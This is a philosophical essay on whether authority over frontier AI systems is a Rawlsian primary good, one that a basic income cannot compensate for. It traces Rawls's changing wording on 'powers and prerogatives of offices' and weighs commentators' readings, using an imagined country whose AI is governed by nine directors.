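# Control over AI as a Rawlsian primary good distinct from income and wealth

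## Rawls's two principles and what it means to control frontier AI

The American political philosopher John Rawls introduced the term "primary goods" for the things citizens need whatever their plan of life. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, revised from the 1971 edition) compares people's positions in society by their shares of these goods, which avoids ranking their religions and careers or measuring their happiness. His later list separates income and wealth from powers and prerogatives, the authority people hold through their offices. Frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time, raises the question of whether authority over such systems is one of those powers and prerogatives, and whether money could make up for its absence.

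In an imaginary country, AI systems do most of the work, and every adult receives 100,000 dollars a year from the proceeds. People vote, speak and worship as they please, and the courts are honest. Nine directors of the one company that builds the systems decide which requests the systems refuse, whom they serve and when the company replaces them. The other forty million residents have no part in these decisions. One resident might see no injustice in this, since she has more than her grandparents ever expected to have and somebody has to run the company. Her neighbour might object that nobody asked him, and that the yearly payment doesn't make up for having no say. Rawls's theory offers some support for both views.

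### The two principles and their order

Rawls's theory applies first to the basic structure, which is a society's main political, economic and social institutions taken as one system. It includes the constitution, markets, property law and the family. Rawls singled it out because its effects on people's lives are deep and begin at birth. People do not choose the institutions they are born under, and these institutions favour some starting places over others.

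Principles for the basic structure do not directly govern the inside of every organisation within it. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) gave the example of churches, which may excommunicate heretics but may not burn them. Just background institutions limit what churches, firms and universities can do and otherwise leave them to their own rules. Rawls declined to draw a sharp boundary around the basic structure, partly because a sharp definition might prejudge what future conditions call for. The fact that an AI developer is a company therefore does not settle whether it belongs to the basic structure.

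The restatement also has the latest wording of the two principles. Under the first principle, everyone has the same full set of basic liberties. Rawls listed these as freedom of thought and conscience, political liberties such as voting, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the protections of the rule of law. He also required that the political liberties have what he called their fair value, meaning that equally able and motivated citizens should have roughly equal chances of political influence, whatever their wealth. The list does not include a right to own means of production, which Rawls had written in the earlier book is not a basic liberty. The owners of an AI developer therefore cannot defend their command of it as a liberty that the first principle protects.

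The second principle governs social and economic inequalities and has two parts. Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same chance of reaching any office, whatever their class of origin. Letting anyone apply is not enough, since a child from a poor family may never get the schooling needed to qualify. The difference principle requires that social and economic inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls applied the second principle to inequalities of authority in the design of organisations as well as to incomes, so his theory does not rule out all arrangements in which some people have authority over others.

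Rawls puts these requirements in lexical order, which means society must satisfy each one before applying the next. The first principle comes before the second, and within the second, fair equality of opportunity comes before the difference principle.

Suppose a government can choose between two constitutions. Under one, everybody votes and the poorest citizens have 30,000 dollars a year. Under the other, a tenth of the citizens lose the vote and the poorest have 90,000. In a lexical order that puts the vote first, no sum of money would justify choosing the second constitution, whereas some sum would if votes and dollars each carried a fixed weight. Rawls remarks in a footnote that a continuous utility function cannot, in general, represent a lexical order, which is consistent with the order having no rate of exchange between goods. He wrote that infringements of the basic liberties cannot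 be "justified, or compensated for, by greater social and economic advantages". Compensation here means justifying someone's lack of one good by giving them more of another.

Rawls also described a looser view than the two principles, which he called the general conception of justice. It requires an equal distribution of liberty, opportunity, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect, unless an unequal distribution of any of them is to everyone's advantage. Under this conception, people may justly give up certain political rights for a large economic return if everyone ends up better off than with equal shares. Rawls granted that such an exchange is possible, at least in theory, but the two principles in lexical order forbid it.

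Liberty and income are distinct goods under both Rawls's general conception and his two principles, but only the general conception allows income to compensate for lost liberty. The two principles rule this out through a priority rule, which needs its own argument. Rawls argued for the priority of liberty on the grounds that free persons have a highest-order interest in how social institutions shape all their other interests, and that they give first place to their freedom to revise their aims. Showing that authority over AI is distinct from income therefore does not show that income cannot compensate for a lack of that authority. That would require a comparable argument for giving authority over AI priority over income.

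The priority of liberty also applies only where a society can effectively establish the basic liberties. A society that cannot do so may restrict them only as far as the restriction helps to bring about the conditions for enjoying them in full. Rawls later added that the priority does not presuppose a high level of wealth. His example of a forbidden trade is denying political liberties to a group that might use them to block policies needed for economic growth. A country that can pay every adult 100,000 dollars could hardly justify restricting equal liberty on the grounds that it is too poor.

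At its upper levels, the ordering allows a loss to be justified only by a gain of the same kind. A less extensive liberty must strengthen the whole system of liberty that everyone shares, and a less than equal liberty must be acceptable to those who have less of it. An inequality of opportunity must enlarge the opportunities of the people with fewer, and raising their income instead does not count. The difference principle is less strict. It allows both income and authority to vary, and a gain in one may offset a shortfall in the other. Whether 100,000 dollars a year can answer the neighbour's complaint therefore depends a good deal on which principle the complaint falls under.

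### Primary goods and the least advantaged

Rawls distinguished five kinds of primary goods in the restatement:

1. the basic rights and liberties;
2. freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, against a background of diverse opportunities;
3. "powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of authority and responsibility";
4. income and wealth;
5. the social bases of self-respect, meaning those features of institutions that normally sustain citizens' sense of their own worth.

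Rawls's five primary goods include authority and money as separate entries, although the shorter list in *A Theory of Justice* had no entry for authority. On his account, people need all five as citizens, meaning as persons who can understand and act on principles of justice, and who can form, revise and pursue their own view of what is good in life. Craving something does not make it a primary good, and two people with equal shares count as equally well off even if one of them is miserable. Rawls wanted the comparison to rest on publicly visible facts, such as which rights people have and what income they can expect. So neither the resident's happiness with her cheque nor her neighbour's resentment settles the question.

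The least advantaged are the people with the lowest expectations of primary goods over a complete life. In principle, an index that ranks people by their combined shares of these goods would identify them. But where everyone already has equal liberties and fair opportunities, Rawls simply identified the least advantaged as the income class with the lowest expectations.

The shortcut rests on the assumption that people with more authority are generally better off in other respects too, so income can serve as a guide to both. Rawls stated this assumption openly in the earlier book and thought it safe enough for his purposes. It fails in the invented country. If the nine directors draw the same 100,000 dollars as everybody else, comparing incomes identifies no least advantaged group, even though nine people hold authority that forty million lack. A measure based on income alone could not detect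 an injustice to the forty million, though this does not prove that they suffer one.

Rawls defended the two principles by asking what people would agree to in the original position, an imagined choice of principles made behind a veil of ignorance. The parties do not know their class or social position, sex, race, talents or conception of the good. They keep their general knowledge, which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* includes facts about psychology, economics and political sociology. A man who knew he would be one of the nine directors might propose a principle that leaves directors alone, but behind the veil he does not know this. The agreement is hypothetical and does not bind anyone as a signed contract does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it serves to show what people's existing convictions about justice commit them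 to. Rawls argued that the parties would prefer his two principles to the principle of utility, and he related their choice to the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best.

### What control over frontier AI is

Control over frontier AI is the authority to decide whether to train a frontier system, whether to release it, how it behaves, who has access to it, and whether to shut it down. Decisions about behaviour include which requests the system refuses and whose instructions it follows when two users want opposite things. Decisions about access include whether to offer it to some customers but not the public, and whether to sell it abroad.

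The word "authority" excludes some abilities that people might call power. An engineer with the right password could wreck a training run, but she has no authority to do so. A thief who copies and runs a system can make it do what he likes, but he holds no office. The social goods Rawls had in mind depend on institutions, whose public rules define what a person may do. An ability that someone has only by breaking those rules is not a candidate for Rawls's list of primary goods, however dangerous it is.

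The five decisions can be divided among different people or bodies. A board may decide on release while only a government agency can order a shutdown, and a committee may have a veto without being able to start anything. Control therefore comes in shares, which can be as small as a single vote in a large electorate. The nine directors together hold all of it. A reform that gave the residents a vote on how the systems behave, but left training and release to the directors, would spread only part of the control.

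Controlling AI is different from using it, owning shares in a developer or receiving a developer's profits, though people can easily confuse them. Four invented people illustrate the difference. A translator uses a frontier system all day and tells it what to translate, within limits that somebody else has set. She owns no shares, receives none of the profits and has no say over the next version. A retired teacher holds non-voting shares in a developer that has yet to earn a profit. He never uses its products and has no say in its decisions. A farmer has no shares and no computer, but she gets a payment every spring because her country taxes developers' profits and divides the money among its residents. A civil servant on a fixed salary sits on a panel with the authority to shut a system down. He is the only one of the four with any control, although he does not use the system, own any of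 the company or receive its profits.

In real companies, ownership, control, profits and use of the product often go together, but rules can separate them. A founder with a majority of the voting shares has control because she owns those shares, and she will probably take profits and use the product as well. Giving every citizen stock in an AI developer would spread ownership, but it would spread control only if the stock carried votes, and only over those of the five decisions that shareholders could influence by voting. Paying every citizen from the profits would not change who has control unless the plan also changed who makes the decisions.

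The neighbour in the invented country has the money and may use the systems as much as anyone, but he has no share in the five decisions. Does that kind of authority belong among the powers and prerogatives that Rawls counted as a primary good? If it does, can a large enough income compensate people who lack it?

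## What Rawls meant by powers and prerogatives of offices

Rawls never defined the powers and prerogatives of offices, and he changed his wording for them several times over thirty years. In 1975 he seemed to disown the idea, but he later returned to it more fully. Anyone who wants to put authority over AI in this category has to infer its purpose from a few scattered remarks.

### The first and revised editions

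The list of primary goods in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* has no entry for authority, but the original list did. In 1971, Rawls gave the chief social primary goods as "rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth". He wrote that the rules of major institutions define people's powers as well as their liberties, and he referred to "organizational powers" and "offices of command". A reader of that edition could fairly conclude that Rawls thought every rational person would want more of the kind of power a minister or a factory manager has.

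Rawls revised *A Theory of Justice* in February and March 1975 for its German translation, though the new wording did not appear in English until 1999. In the passages on primary goods, he either replaced "power" and "powers" with another word or deleted them.

| Subject of the passage | 1971 edition | Revised edition |
|---|---|---|
| The broad list of primary goods | "rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth" | "rights, liberties, and opportunities, and income and wealth" |
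| What the rules of major institutions define | "liberties and powers" | "liberties and opportunities" |
| The goods that vary, besides income and wealth | "the powers and prerogatives of authority" | "the rights and prerogatives of authority" |
| Inequalities that might benefit everyone | "inequalities of wealth and organizational powers" | "inequalities of wealth and differences in authority" |
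| What income and wealth go along with | "power and authority" | "differences in authority and responsibility" |

The first and third rows are hard to reconcile because the revised edition's list leaves out something that the edition treats as a primary good. Rawls dropped powers from the broad list without replacing them. On the next page, however, he named income, wealth, and the rights and prerogatives of authority as the primary goods that people may still hold unequally once their liberties are equal and their opportunities fair.

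Rawls edited this phrase, changing "powers" to "rights" and keeping "prerogatives", so he probably didn't just forget to delete it. It seems more likely that he still thought of the prerogatives of authority as a primary good and had come to dislike the word "powers". He may also have thought that "rights" or "opportunities" already covered these prerogatives, since he offered the list only as broad categories.

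In his preface to the revised edition, Rawls explains a larger change but does not mention these. In 1971 he described primary goods as things a rational person wants whatever else she wants, which left it unclear whether human psychology alone fixed the list. In the revision, he described them as what people need as free and equal citizens. Authority had an uncertain place on the older account because many people do not want to be in charge of anything. Their reluctance matters less on the newer account, but anyone who defends including authority on the list has to say what citizens need it for.

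### The 1975 disclaimer and the later lists

In a note to his 1975 essay "Fairness to Goodness", Rawls wrote, "That political and economic power is a primary good I never meant to say", and added that any passage open to that interpretation needed correcting. *Cooperating as Peers* (Celentano 2019), a doctoral thesis on justice and work, quotes the note. On its face, the note counts against the idea that control over AI could be a primary good, since command of a frontier developer looks like economic power and possibly political power too.

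Celentano finds the note inconsistent with the description of the good in *Political Liberalism* (1993), and at one point she treats the note as Rawls's later view. She cites it from his *Collected Papers* (1999), but that volume is a reprint, and the preface to Rawls's restatement dates the note to 1975. Rawls therefore wrote the disclaimer before his fuller descriptions of the good, so it cannot be a retraction of them.

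In "Social Unity and Primary Goods" (1982), as Celentano quotes him, Rawls wrote that people need the powers and prerogatives of offices to "give scope to various self-governing and social capacities of the self". This is his clearest account of what the good is for. A woman elected to run a housing cooperative, for example, has to hear complaints, weigh repairs against rents, and defend her decisions to neighbours who dislike them. She uses abilities that she would not use as a tenant who only pays her rent, and a larger income would not by itself give her occasion to use them.

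The same account creates a difficulty for the claim about AI, because many offices give scope to these capacities, including seats on school boards and posts in trade unions. In the imaginary country with nine directors, the neighbour might chair the local hospital and govern himself and others there without deciding anything about AI. If the good consists only in having some scope of this kind, his exclusion from the directors' five decisions does not show that he has too little of it. He would have to argue that those decisions now settle so much that he has little left to decide as chairman. That might be true of some future society, but it depends on how far AI has displaced other authority and doesn't follow from Rawls's phrase.

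In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls located the relevant offices "in the political and economic institutions of the basic structure", so he evidently did not mean government posts alone. The version in the restatement adds "authority" to "responsibility" and leaves out the reference to political and economic institutions. There is little reason to make much of the omission, since the two lists are roughly contemporary and there is no sign that Rawls intended either to correct the other. According to Erin Kelly, who edited the restatement, it began as lectures in the 1980s and was close to its final form by 1989, and Rawls revised it again in the early 1990s while he was completing *Political Liberalism*.

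Rawls explained every good on the restatement's list of five except the powers and prerogatives of offices. He also left them out of his reply to the economist Amartya Sen, who had objected that primary goods measure what people have and neglect what they are able to do. Rawls replied that political liberties serve citizens' sense of justice, civil liberties and free choice of occupation serve their capacity to form and pursue a view of what is good, and income and wealth serve a wide range of ends. He did not mention the purpose he had given the powers of offices in 1982, the exercise of people's capacities, although it was close to Sen's concern.

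### Telling a prerogative from power

In *Rawls*, Freeman (2007), a former student of Rawls who also edited his papers, thinks Rawls could consistently deny that power is a primary good and keep the prerogatives of office on his list. On his interpretation, "powers" means the legal and institutional abilities that go with offices and social positions, not a general ability to bring things about or a capacity to dominate or control other people. Most of Freeman's examples are modest, such as teachers, electricians, plumbers and accountants, who need certain powers to do their jobs. A plumber's licence may allow her to connect a house to the water main, but it doesn't give her power over the people who live on the street.

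A thief who runs a stolen AI system has power without an office, and a ceremonial president may have almost no power despite having the prerogative of signing bills and receiving ambassadors. But many prerogatives of office are powers over other people. When a judge sends someone to prison, she exercises a legal ability of her office and thereby controls what happens to that person. The same is true of a factory manager who decides who will work the night shift. Rawls could not have kept these prerogatives on his list while excluding all control over others, and he wrote of positions of "authority". Freeman's definition is right about where the powers come from, but it is too narrow if it excludes the judge and the manager.

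A narrower interpretation of the 1975 note avoids this problem. Rawls may have been denying only that power as such, meaning the ability to get one's way in politics or the market, is an advantage for purposes of justice. He could still count the authority that public rules attach to a position as a primary good. This would also explain why he removed "powers" from the revised text that same year but kept "prerogatives of authority". Perhaps he instead changed his mind between 1975 and 1982, but then it is hard to explain why he kept the prerogatives in the 1975 revision.

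On the narrower interpretation, the disclaimer covers only some of what the neighbour might complain about. The directors' authority to replace a system is a prerogative. The company's hold over ministers who fear losing its investment, and over customers who cannot manage without it, is power and would not count as a primary good, however much of it the company had. Rawls had other grounds for limiting the influence of wealth on politics, notably the fair value of the political liberties, but they do not depend on including powers and prerogatives of offices in the list of primary goods.

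The second boundary is between authority and wealth, and Rawls did not draw it sharply. In the restatement, he wrote that people can have partial control over wealth as members of groups, as a religious sect has over church property or a faculty over a university's funds, and he was willing to count this in the index under income and wealth. Freeman likewise takes wealth in Rawls to include the control or use of any resources with a market value. His example is a monk who has no income but has the use of a library, a private room, a chapel and gardens, and is in this sense much wealthier than a poor person. A frontier AI system has a market value, so someone could argue that control over it is a form of wealth and not a distinct good.

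The best reply relies on a phrase in the restatement, where Rawls described income and wealth as all-purpose means "having an exchange value". A person can trade them for whatever her plans require. By this test, the authority of a public licensing board member is not wealth, because she cannot lawfully sell her vote. A founder who controls a developer through her voting shares can sell those shares and the votes that come with them, so her position is partly wealth and partly authority. A director who owns no shares has only the authority. Rawls did not apply the test consistently, since he treated a professor's say over the university's endowment as wealth even though she cannot sell it. Still, the test separates most official authority from wealth.

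### Why income could stand in for authority

Celentano quotes the philosopher Samuel Arnold, who in 2012 called the powers and prerogatives of offices "the most neglected primary good". Rawls neglected them partly because he used income to identify the least advantaged. He supposed that for the most part each person holds two relevant positions, one as an equal citizen and the other in the distribution of income and wealth. He thought people generally enter other positions voluntarily, so he saw no need to judge the basic structure from the point of view of, say, dairy farmers. He also took income and wealth to be "sufficiently correlated with differences in authority and responsibility".

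By the time of the restatement, Rawls's diagram of the difference principle used an index of primary goods that meant a person's prospects of income and wealth over a complete life. Authority was still on his list of primary goods but was no longer part of the index. He called the version that identifies the least advantaged by income and wealth the "simplest form" of the principle, which suggests that a more complicated form could include authority, though he did not work one out.

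Rawls offered no evidence for the correlation. It was a reasonable guess about a society in which most people live on their wages, because jobs with more authority usually pay more. But even a perfect correlation would only show who is worst off, and would not always show which policy is better for them. Suppose a firm's managers earn 90,000 dollars and have wide authority, its supervisors earn 50,000 and have a little, and its labourers earn 30,000 and have none. The labourers have the least of both goods, so we can identify them as worst off without deciding how many dollars authority is worth. Now suppose the firm can either raise their pay to 34,000 or raise it to 31,000 and give them two seats on the board. The managers would still have the most of both goods and the labourers the least under either plan, so deciding which plan is better for the labourers requires weighing money against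 authority.

Rawls wrote in 1971 that the correlation was close enough "to avoid an index problem", the problem of combining different goods into one measure. He left these words out of the revised edition. This made the passage more accurate, because we can use the correlation to identify the worst-off group but not to determine what would improve its position. In both editions, he acknowledged that we would have to rely on intuition to weigh the goods of the least advantaged.

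In the imaginary country, where the correlation does not hold at all, neither of Rawls's two positions accounts for the neighbour's complaint, because he has the same vote as a director and the same income. It is also hard to say that he entered his position voluntarily, since he only lives in a country where nine other people make the decisions.

Paying the directors five million dollars each would restore the correlation, and the other forty million residents would again count as the less advantaged by income. But the measure would reflect the directors' salaries, not their authority. If the government later taxed those salaries back down to 100,000 dollars, the measured inequality would vanish, but the nine directors would still decide which requests the systems refuse. The same problem arises wherever people's incomes can change while their authority stays the same, or the reverse, not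 only in the unusual case of equal incomes.

A strong correlation between pay and rank across a whole population would not rule out the problem either. In a country of forty million, the link could hold in nearly every office, shop and hospital and fail only for nine poorly paid people who control the AI systems. Those nine would barely change the correlation because it counts every position equally, even though a few positions may involve decisions that affect everyone else.

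In a more ordinary example from Freeman, welfare-state capitalism raises unskilled workers' wages by 25 per cent, but also strengthens owners so much that managers can demand longer hours, shorter holidays and greater, even arbitrary, control over the work. If the index counts authority and the social bases of self-respect as well as income, the workers may have gained little or nothing. Freeman uses the example to explain why Rawls preferred a property-owning democracy, an economy that spreads the ownership of capital widely from the start. He admits that the argument is conjectural, since what Rawls wrote is consistent with it but does not directly imply it. Even so, if authority is to count in practice, Rawls's list commits him to weighing such losses of control against gains in income.

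### Four readings of the good

Commentators disagree considerably about what this good contains. Celentano reports that Nir Eyal (2005) understood it as political influence. She objects that Rawls expressly included economic institutions in *Political Liberalism*, which seems to rule out the idea that he meant only political influence. Eyal's reading also fits awkwardly with the fair value of the political liberties. If the first principle already requires roughly equal chances of political influence, it is odd for the same thing to be among the goods that may vary under the second. The overlap is not complete, since a minister has more influence than a voter even where everyone had a fair chance of becoming minister, but on this reading the good adds little to what the first principle already covers.

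On Freeman's broader reading, a great many people have some of this good, because many trades and professions come with powers. In an ordinary economy, the neighbour might have a fair amount of it as an electrician. In a country where AI systems do most of the work, many people would lose those positions. That loss is different from having no say over the AI systems, and a society could remedy one without remedying the other. For instance, it could keep electricians in charge of electrical work and leave every decision about the AI systems to the nine directors.

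Arnold started from the phrase about self-governing and social capacities. Rawls had put the social bases of self-respect on his list rather than self-respect itself, which is an attitude. As Celentano reconstructs the argument, Arnold similarly treated positions of authority and responsibility as the social conditions that develop capacities within a person. He then added intelligence and virtuosity to those capacities, citing a 1982 study by Kohn and Schooler, which found that men whose jobs let them direct their own work became more flexible in their thinking, while jobs that limited self-direction had the opposite effect. Arnold therefore expanded the good to "positions of authority, responsibility, and complexity".

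Arnold claimed only that his version was Rawlsian in spirit. If self-directed work develops people's minds, as the evidence he cited suggests, that is a reason to care about who gets such work, but it does not show that Rawls meant "powers and prerogatives of offices" to include complexity. Rafeeq Hasan made a similar point in 2015. According to Celentano, Hasan accepted that the good clearly relates to the distribution of authority but denied that it therefore concerns meaningful work. Celentano adds that a person can have complex tasks and still work under unjust conditions. A software engineer, for example, may solve problems that few people could but have no say in what her company builds.

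Hasan gives the plainest reading, on which the good concerns how an institution divides authority among its positions or roles. This fits both the wording Rawls kept in 1975 and the economic institutions he mentioned in 1993, and it doesn't depend on whether the work is interesting. It also agrees with the better part of Freeman's definition, which describes the good as an ability that public rules attach to a person's position. Hasan describes how people come to have more or less of that ability. His reading does not explain why citizens need authority, so that explanation has to come from the purpose Rawls gave in 1982.

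Celentano is more doubtful of attempts to find workplace control in Rawls's index. She sees reasons to connect the powers and prerogatives of offices with authority in the workplace, and she prefers authority to the complexity of work as a concern of justice, since workers with a real say could also press for better tasks. But she concludes that Rawls did not include workplace control in the index, and that the attempts to find it there are often consistent with his writings but don't follow from them. Her conclusion is a fair account of what Rawls explicitly endorsed, though it leaves open whether the entry, as he worded it, covers more than he had in mind.

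Who counts as having the good at an AI developer depends on the reading. Suppose a donor with no position there can persuade the government to change its policy on AI. An engineer at the company does exceptionally difficult work but has no vote on anything, and a retired accountant sits on the board that approves or rejects each release. On Eyal's reading the donor has a good deal of the good, but he would fail Freeman's test because he holds no office. The complexity of the engineer's work counts heavily in her favour on Arnold's reading, while on Hasan's she has little beyond whatever authority her role carries. The accountant has a share of the authority itself, even if she finds the meetings dull and makes her decisions quickly. Of the three, she has what the neighbour says he lacks, and on Hasan's reading it is a primary good if a seat on a developer's board is the sort of office Rawls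 had in mind.

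## Whether authority over frontier AI is an office in Rawls's sense

A seat on an AI developer's board gives its holder one of Rawls's primary goods only if it is the kind of office he had in mind. He never explained how to recognise such an office, but his remarks suggest four conditions:

1. Public rules attach the holder's powers to the position, so that anyone who fills it has them.
2. Holding the position exercises what Rawls in 1982 called the self-governing and social capacities of the self.
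3. The institution has deep effects on people's lives that begin at birth.
4. The position lies in the main political or economic institutions.

The condition about effects comes from Rawls's reason for singling out the basic structure, and it applies to an institution as a whole. A junior tax inspector may deal with only a few hundred households a year, but she holds an office in the basic structure because the tax system affects everyone from birth. Deep effects are therefore mainly evidence that an institution is one of society's major institutions.

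Three kinds of people who make decisions about frontier AI have different claims to hold an office in Rawls's sense. A developer's chief executive runs the company with a board of directors. A public official has statutory authority to restrict a model or order it off the market. An engineer at the developer writes the rules for how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses.

### Powers that come with the position

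Rawls defined an institution as a public system of rules that sets out offices and positions, with their rights, duties, powers and immunities. Blanc and Al-Amoudi (2013), in *Corporate institutions in a weakened welfare state*, quote this definition to support using "institution" broadly enough to cover companies, their internal policies and the laws that regulate them. Rawls's own examples include games and rituals as well as trials and parliaments. A goalkeeper's permission to handle the ball would meet the condition about rules, so a position can meet it without mattering to a theory of justice.

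The positions of chief executive and board member easily meet Rawls's definition of an office. Company law and the company's charter give them their powers, and a new chief executive has those powers from her first day, whatever her talents. Suppose a developer has built a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. The board could sell an ordinary version to everyone and let only a small group of testers use the full cyber capabilities. It could cut off a company whose programming tool runs on the model, perhaps because a rival has bought that company. If the next model went beyond its instructions in internal tests, the board could shelve its release.

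Such decisions determine who can use a model, what they can use it for, and whether the public can have it at all. A large customer or a government minister might influence any of them, but only someone in the right position could make them on the company's behalf, as the condition about rules requires.

The official's powers come from a statute, so she meets the condition too. Her authority may be narrower than the board's, since a power to stop a release does not normally include a power to order one.

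The engineer is a harder case. If her rules take effect only when a committee approves them, she is like a lawyer who drafts bills for a parliament and may choose nearly every word of a law without having a vote on it. She may still have great influence, because the committee is busy and trusts her. But that influence doesn't come with her post, and a successor whom the committee trusted less would not inherit it. If the company's procedures let her settle the model's behaviour on her own, even in a limited range of cases, she does have a prerogative.

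### Use of the holder's capacities

People in all three positions can exercise the capacities Rawls mentioned in 1982. Anyone deciding who may use a model's cyber capabilities has to weigh the needs of people defending their own networks against the danger that attackers will want the same help. The official has to hear the developer's objections and give reasons for her order. The engineer must decide, for instance, how the model should respond when a user who may be fifteen asks about safe doses of a drug.

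A director who approves whatever the chief executive proposes would fail the condition, as would an official who only stamps forms, but it excludes very little else. The secretary of a chess club meets it, because she uses her judgement and has to get on with the members, yet a theory of justice need not consider her office. The condition concerns what a position does for the person who holds it, whereas the complaint about AI mostly concerns what the holders decide for everybody else. It therefore gives little help in distinguishing a developer's board from the many other positions that require judgement. That distinction depends mostly on the conditions about effects and about the main institutions.

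### Whether AI is part of the basic structure

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, made an influential case that AI is now part of the basic structure. Gabriel, a research scientist at the AI developer DeepMind, noted that *A Theory of Justice* mentions technology only three times. He proposed that the basic structure consists of sociotechnical systems, meaning practices that people and technology form together. Courts, for example, use algorithms that estimate risk when they decide on bail and parole. Public agencies use similar tools to decide who qualifies for welfare or public housing, and financial firms use them to decide who gets a mortgage or insurance.

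On Gabriel's account, the software changes the practice it is used in. He took an example from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who compared credit scoring with engineering. An engineer doesn't change a bridge by studying it, but when a scoring system labels a borrower a risk and the lender charges him more as a result, he becomes more likely to default.

Gabriel gave two grounds for applying Rawls's principles to these systems. The first is background justice. Even if each market transaction is fair, the results can accumulate until some people are so badly off that they must accept whatever terms the rich offer. Rawls wanted the main institutions to keep correcting this tendency, and Gabriel argued that algorithms now influence whether institutions do so, by helping to decide who gets credit, insurance and public support. The second is that AI systems profoundly and pervasively affect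 people's life chances. They influence who loses food subsidies, how much health care people can claim and how often they encounter the police. These effects can begin at birth, for example when a baby's mother loses her housing benefit because a system wrongly flagged her claim as suspicious.

If Gabriel is right, an organisation cannot justify using AI in public settings by appealing only to its private goals; it needs reasons that people with different moral outlooks could accept. Gabriel concluded from this that developers and users have a duty to test their systems and explain the results in plain language.

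His argument is persuasive about the systems he described, but these were mostly tools that one institution used for one purpose. When a housing office adopts a scoring system, the head of the housing office holds the relevant authority. The company that sold the software may be no more an office of the basic structure than any of the housing office's other suppliers. Extending the argument to a frontier developer would require showing that the developer keeps some authority over what happens inside the institutions that use its model.

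A developer could have such authority. Suppose the courts, banks and housing offices in the imaginary country all run the company's system and follow its recommendations. If the nine directors change how the system treats people with gaps in their work history, they change the terms of bail, credit and housing on the same day, without a decision by any judge or housing official. But if each institution could write its own rules for the system, or buy a different one, the directors would have much less authority over these terms. How far a developer's control extends into the basic structure therefore depends on contracts and technical design as well as on how widely its model is used.

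Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, moved from the systems to their providers. She argued that private companies that provide influential technology should share the responsibilities of the basic structure, because their systems have profound effects, the companies can impose those effects, and regulation alone is not enough. In her view, the people who choose algorithms' decision rules and weights have gained influence over life-changing decisions, so those decisions are no longer made under democratic scrutiny.

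An earlier paper, Westerstrand's *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024), made a broader claim, applying the principles of justice to every organisation that provides or deploys AI. Her grounds were the organisations' impact on people's lives, the limits they place on people's ability to act as free and equal, and their part in securing just background conditions. But these grounds do not fit every such organisation. A dentist who lets an AI assistant book his appointments deploys AI, but this does not profoundly affect anyone's life chances. The narrower claim about providers of influential technology is easier to defend.

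Even the narrower claim concerns responsibilities, which are different from primary goods. Rawls counted the family as part of the basic structure, and parents affect their children's lives from birth as deeply as anyone does, but that doesn't make being a parent one of the offices he meant, which *Political Liberalism* places in political and economic institutions. Westerstrand may be right that AI developers owe the public more than other companies do, but it would take a further argument to show that their directors hold offices whose distribution is a matter of justice.

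### Whether a developer is only an association

The main objection to that further argument is that a developer is a voluntary association, since nobody has to work for it, invest in it or buy from it. Singer (2015), in *There Is No Rawlsian Theory of Corporate Governance*, argued that the corporation is not part of the basic structure, so Rawls's principles of justice do not apply to its governance. He regarded the theory's inability to address corporations as a weakness. As Westerstrand describes Singer's view, leaving corporations out fits Rawls's concern for freedom of association, and a just society would instead regulate businesses from above. In *Rawls Well That Ends Well*, a later response to critics, Singer suggested two other ways to use Rawls in business ethics, neither of which applies the principles of justice to the corporation.

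Rawls's remarks support both answers. He generally classed firms as associations, along with universities and churches. But he also treated ownership of the means of production as a matter for the basic structure, and in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* he left open whether the way firms are run affects citizens' political liberties.

Much of the dispute depends on whether people can leave. Blanc (2016), in *Are Rawlsian Considerations of Corporate Governance Illiberal?*, replied to Singer that employees' ability to leave a firm is not a conclusive reason to exclude its governance from the basic structure. In the case of AI, employees' freedom to leave is only part of the matter. The neighbour in the imaginary country has never worked for the company, so the question for him is whether he can avoid the effects of the directors' decisions while still living in the country.

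Blanc and Al-Amoudi's earlier paper offers a criterion that can be applied to his question. An institution or practice belongs to the basic structure if and only if it affects the primary goods that people can expect in at least one social position that they did not enter voluntarily and cannot escape. For basic liberties, freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, an effect on any such position is enough. For powers and prerogatives, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect, the effect must be on the worst-off position. The criterion applies to informal practices as well as laws, and whether something meets it can change over time.

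Blanc and Al-Amoudi say that ordinary business decisions, such as developing a product or choosing where to build a factory, usually fail this test, because customers can switch suppliers or do without. By that reasoning, a board's decision to cut off a programming tool probably fails too, because programmers can switch to a tool that runs on another developer's model, and most people never use either tool. A company that cannot get a model's full cyber capabilities may find a weaker substitute elsewhere, or manage without one as it did the year before.

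Release decisions differ in that they can affect people who never chose to be customers. If criminals used a widely available model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients could not protect themselves by cancelling a subscription. But the same is true of a chemical plant that might explode. The usual conclusion there is that the law should control what the plant may do, and few people would conclude that its manager holds an office in the basic structure. Release decisions would meet Blanc and Al-Amoudi's criterion only if their effects changed what people in some inescapable position can expect over their lives, and a single accident, however terrible, might not do that.

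The number of developers also matters. In the imaginary country there is only one, so customers cannot switch to another. In 2026 there were several, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a customer refused by one could often go to another. Blanc and Al-Amoudi allow that a group of companies may have a systemic effect that no single small company has. If every developer made its model refuse the same requests, or if every bank used a model from one of three developers with similar rules, people could not avoid the result by switching. The rules for the whole industry might then belong to the basic structure even though no single developer's board did.

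Using Blanc and Al-Amoudi's criterion to support the neighbour raises a further complication, because they based their case for including corporations on the decline of welfare states since the 1970s. Where public support is generous, a worker who dislikes a firm's authoritarian management can afford to leave. Blanc and Al-Amoudi would therefore accept such firms as a matter of private agreement, as long as the firms do not systematically affect the distribution of primary goods. But the worst-off have to take some job where support is thin, so they cannot escape the internal government of firms. Residents of the imaginary country each receive 100,000 dollars a year, so on this argument the nine directors have a better claim to be left alone than the directors of a firm in a country with meagre benefits.

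The payment lets the neighbour refuse to work for the company, but he still lives under its directors' decisions if the courts and banks run its system. Blanc and Al-Amoudi acknowledged a similar difficulty in their proposal to give employees a say in management, since it would leave out people whom a company affects but does not employ. They considered giving those groups representatives in the company, or spending tax money on people who have no part in its decisions. Of the two, only representation would give the neighbour any authority.

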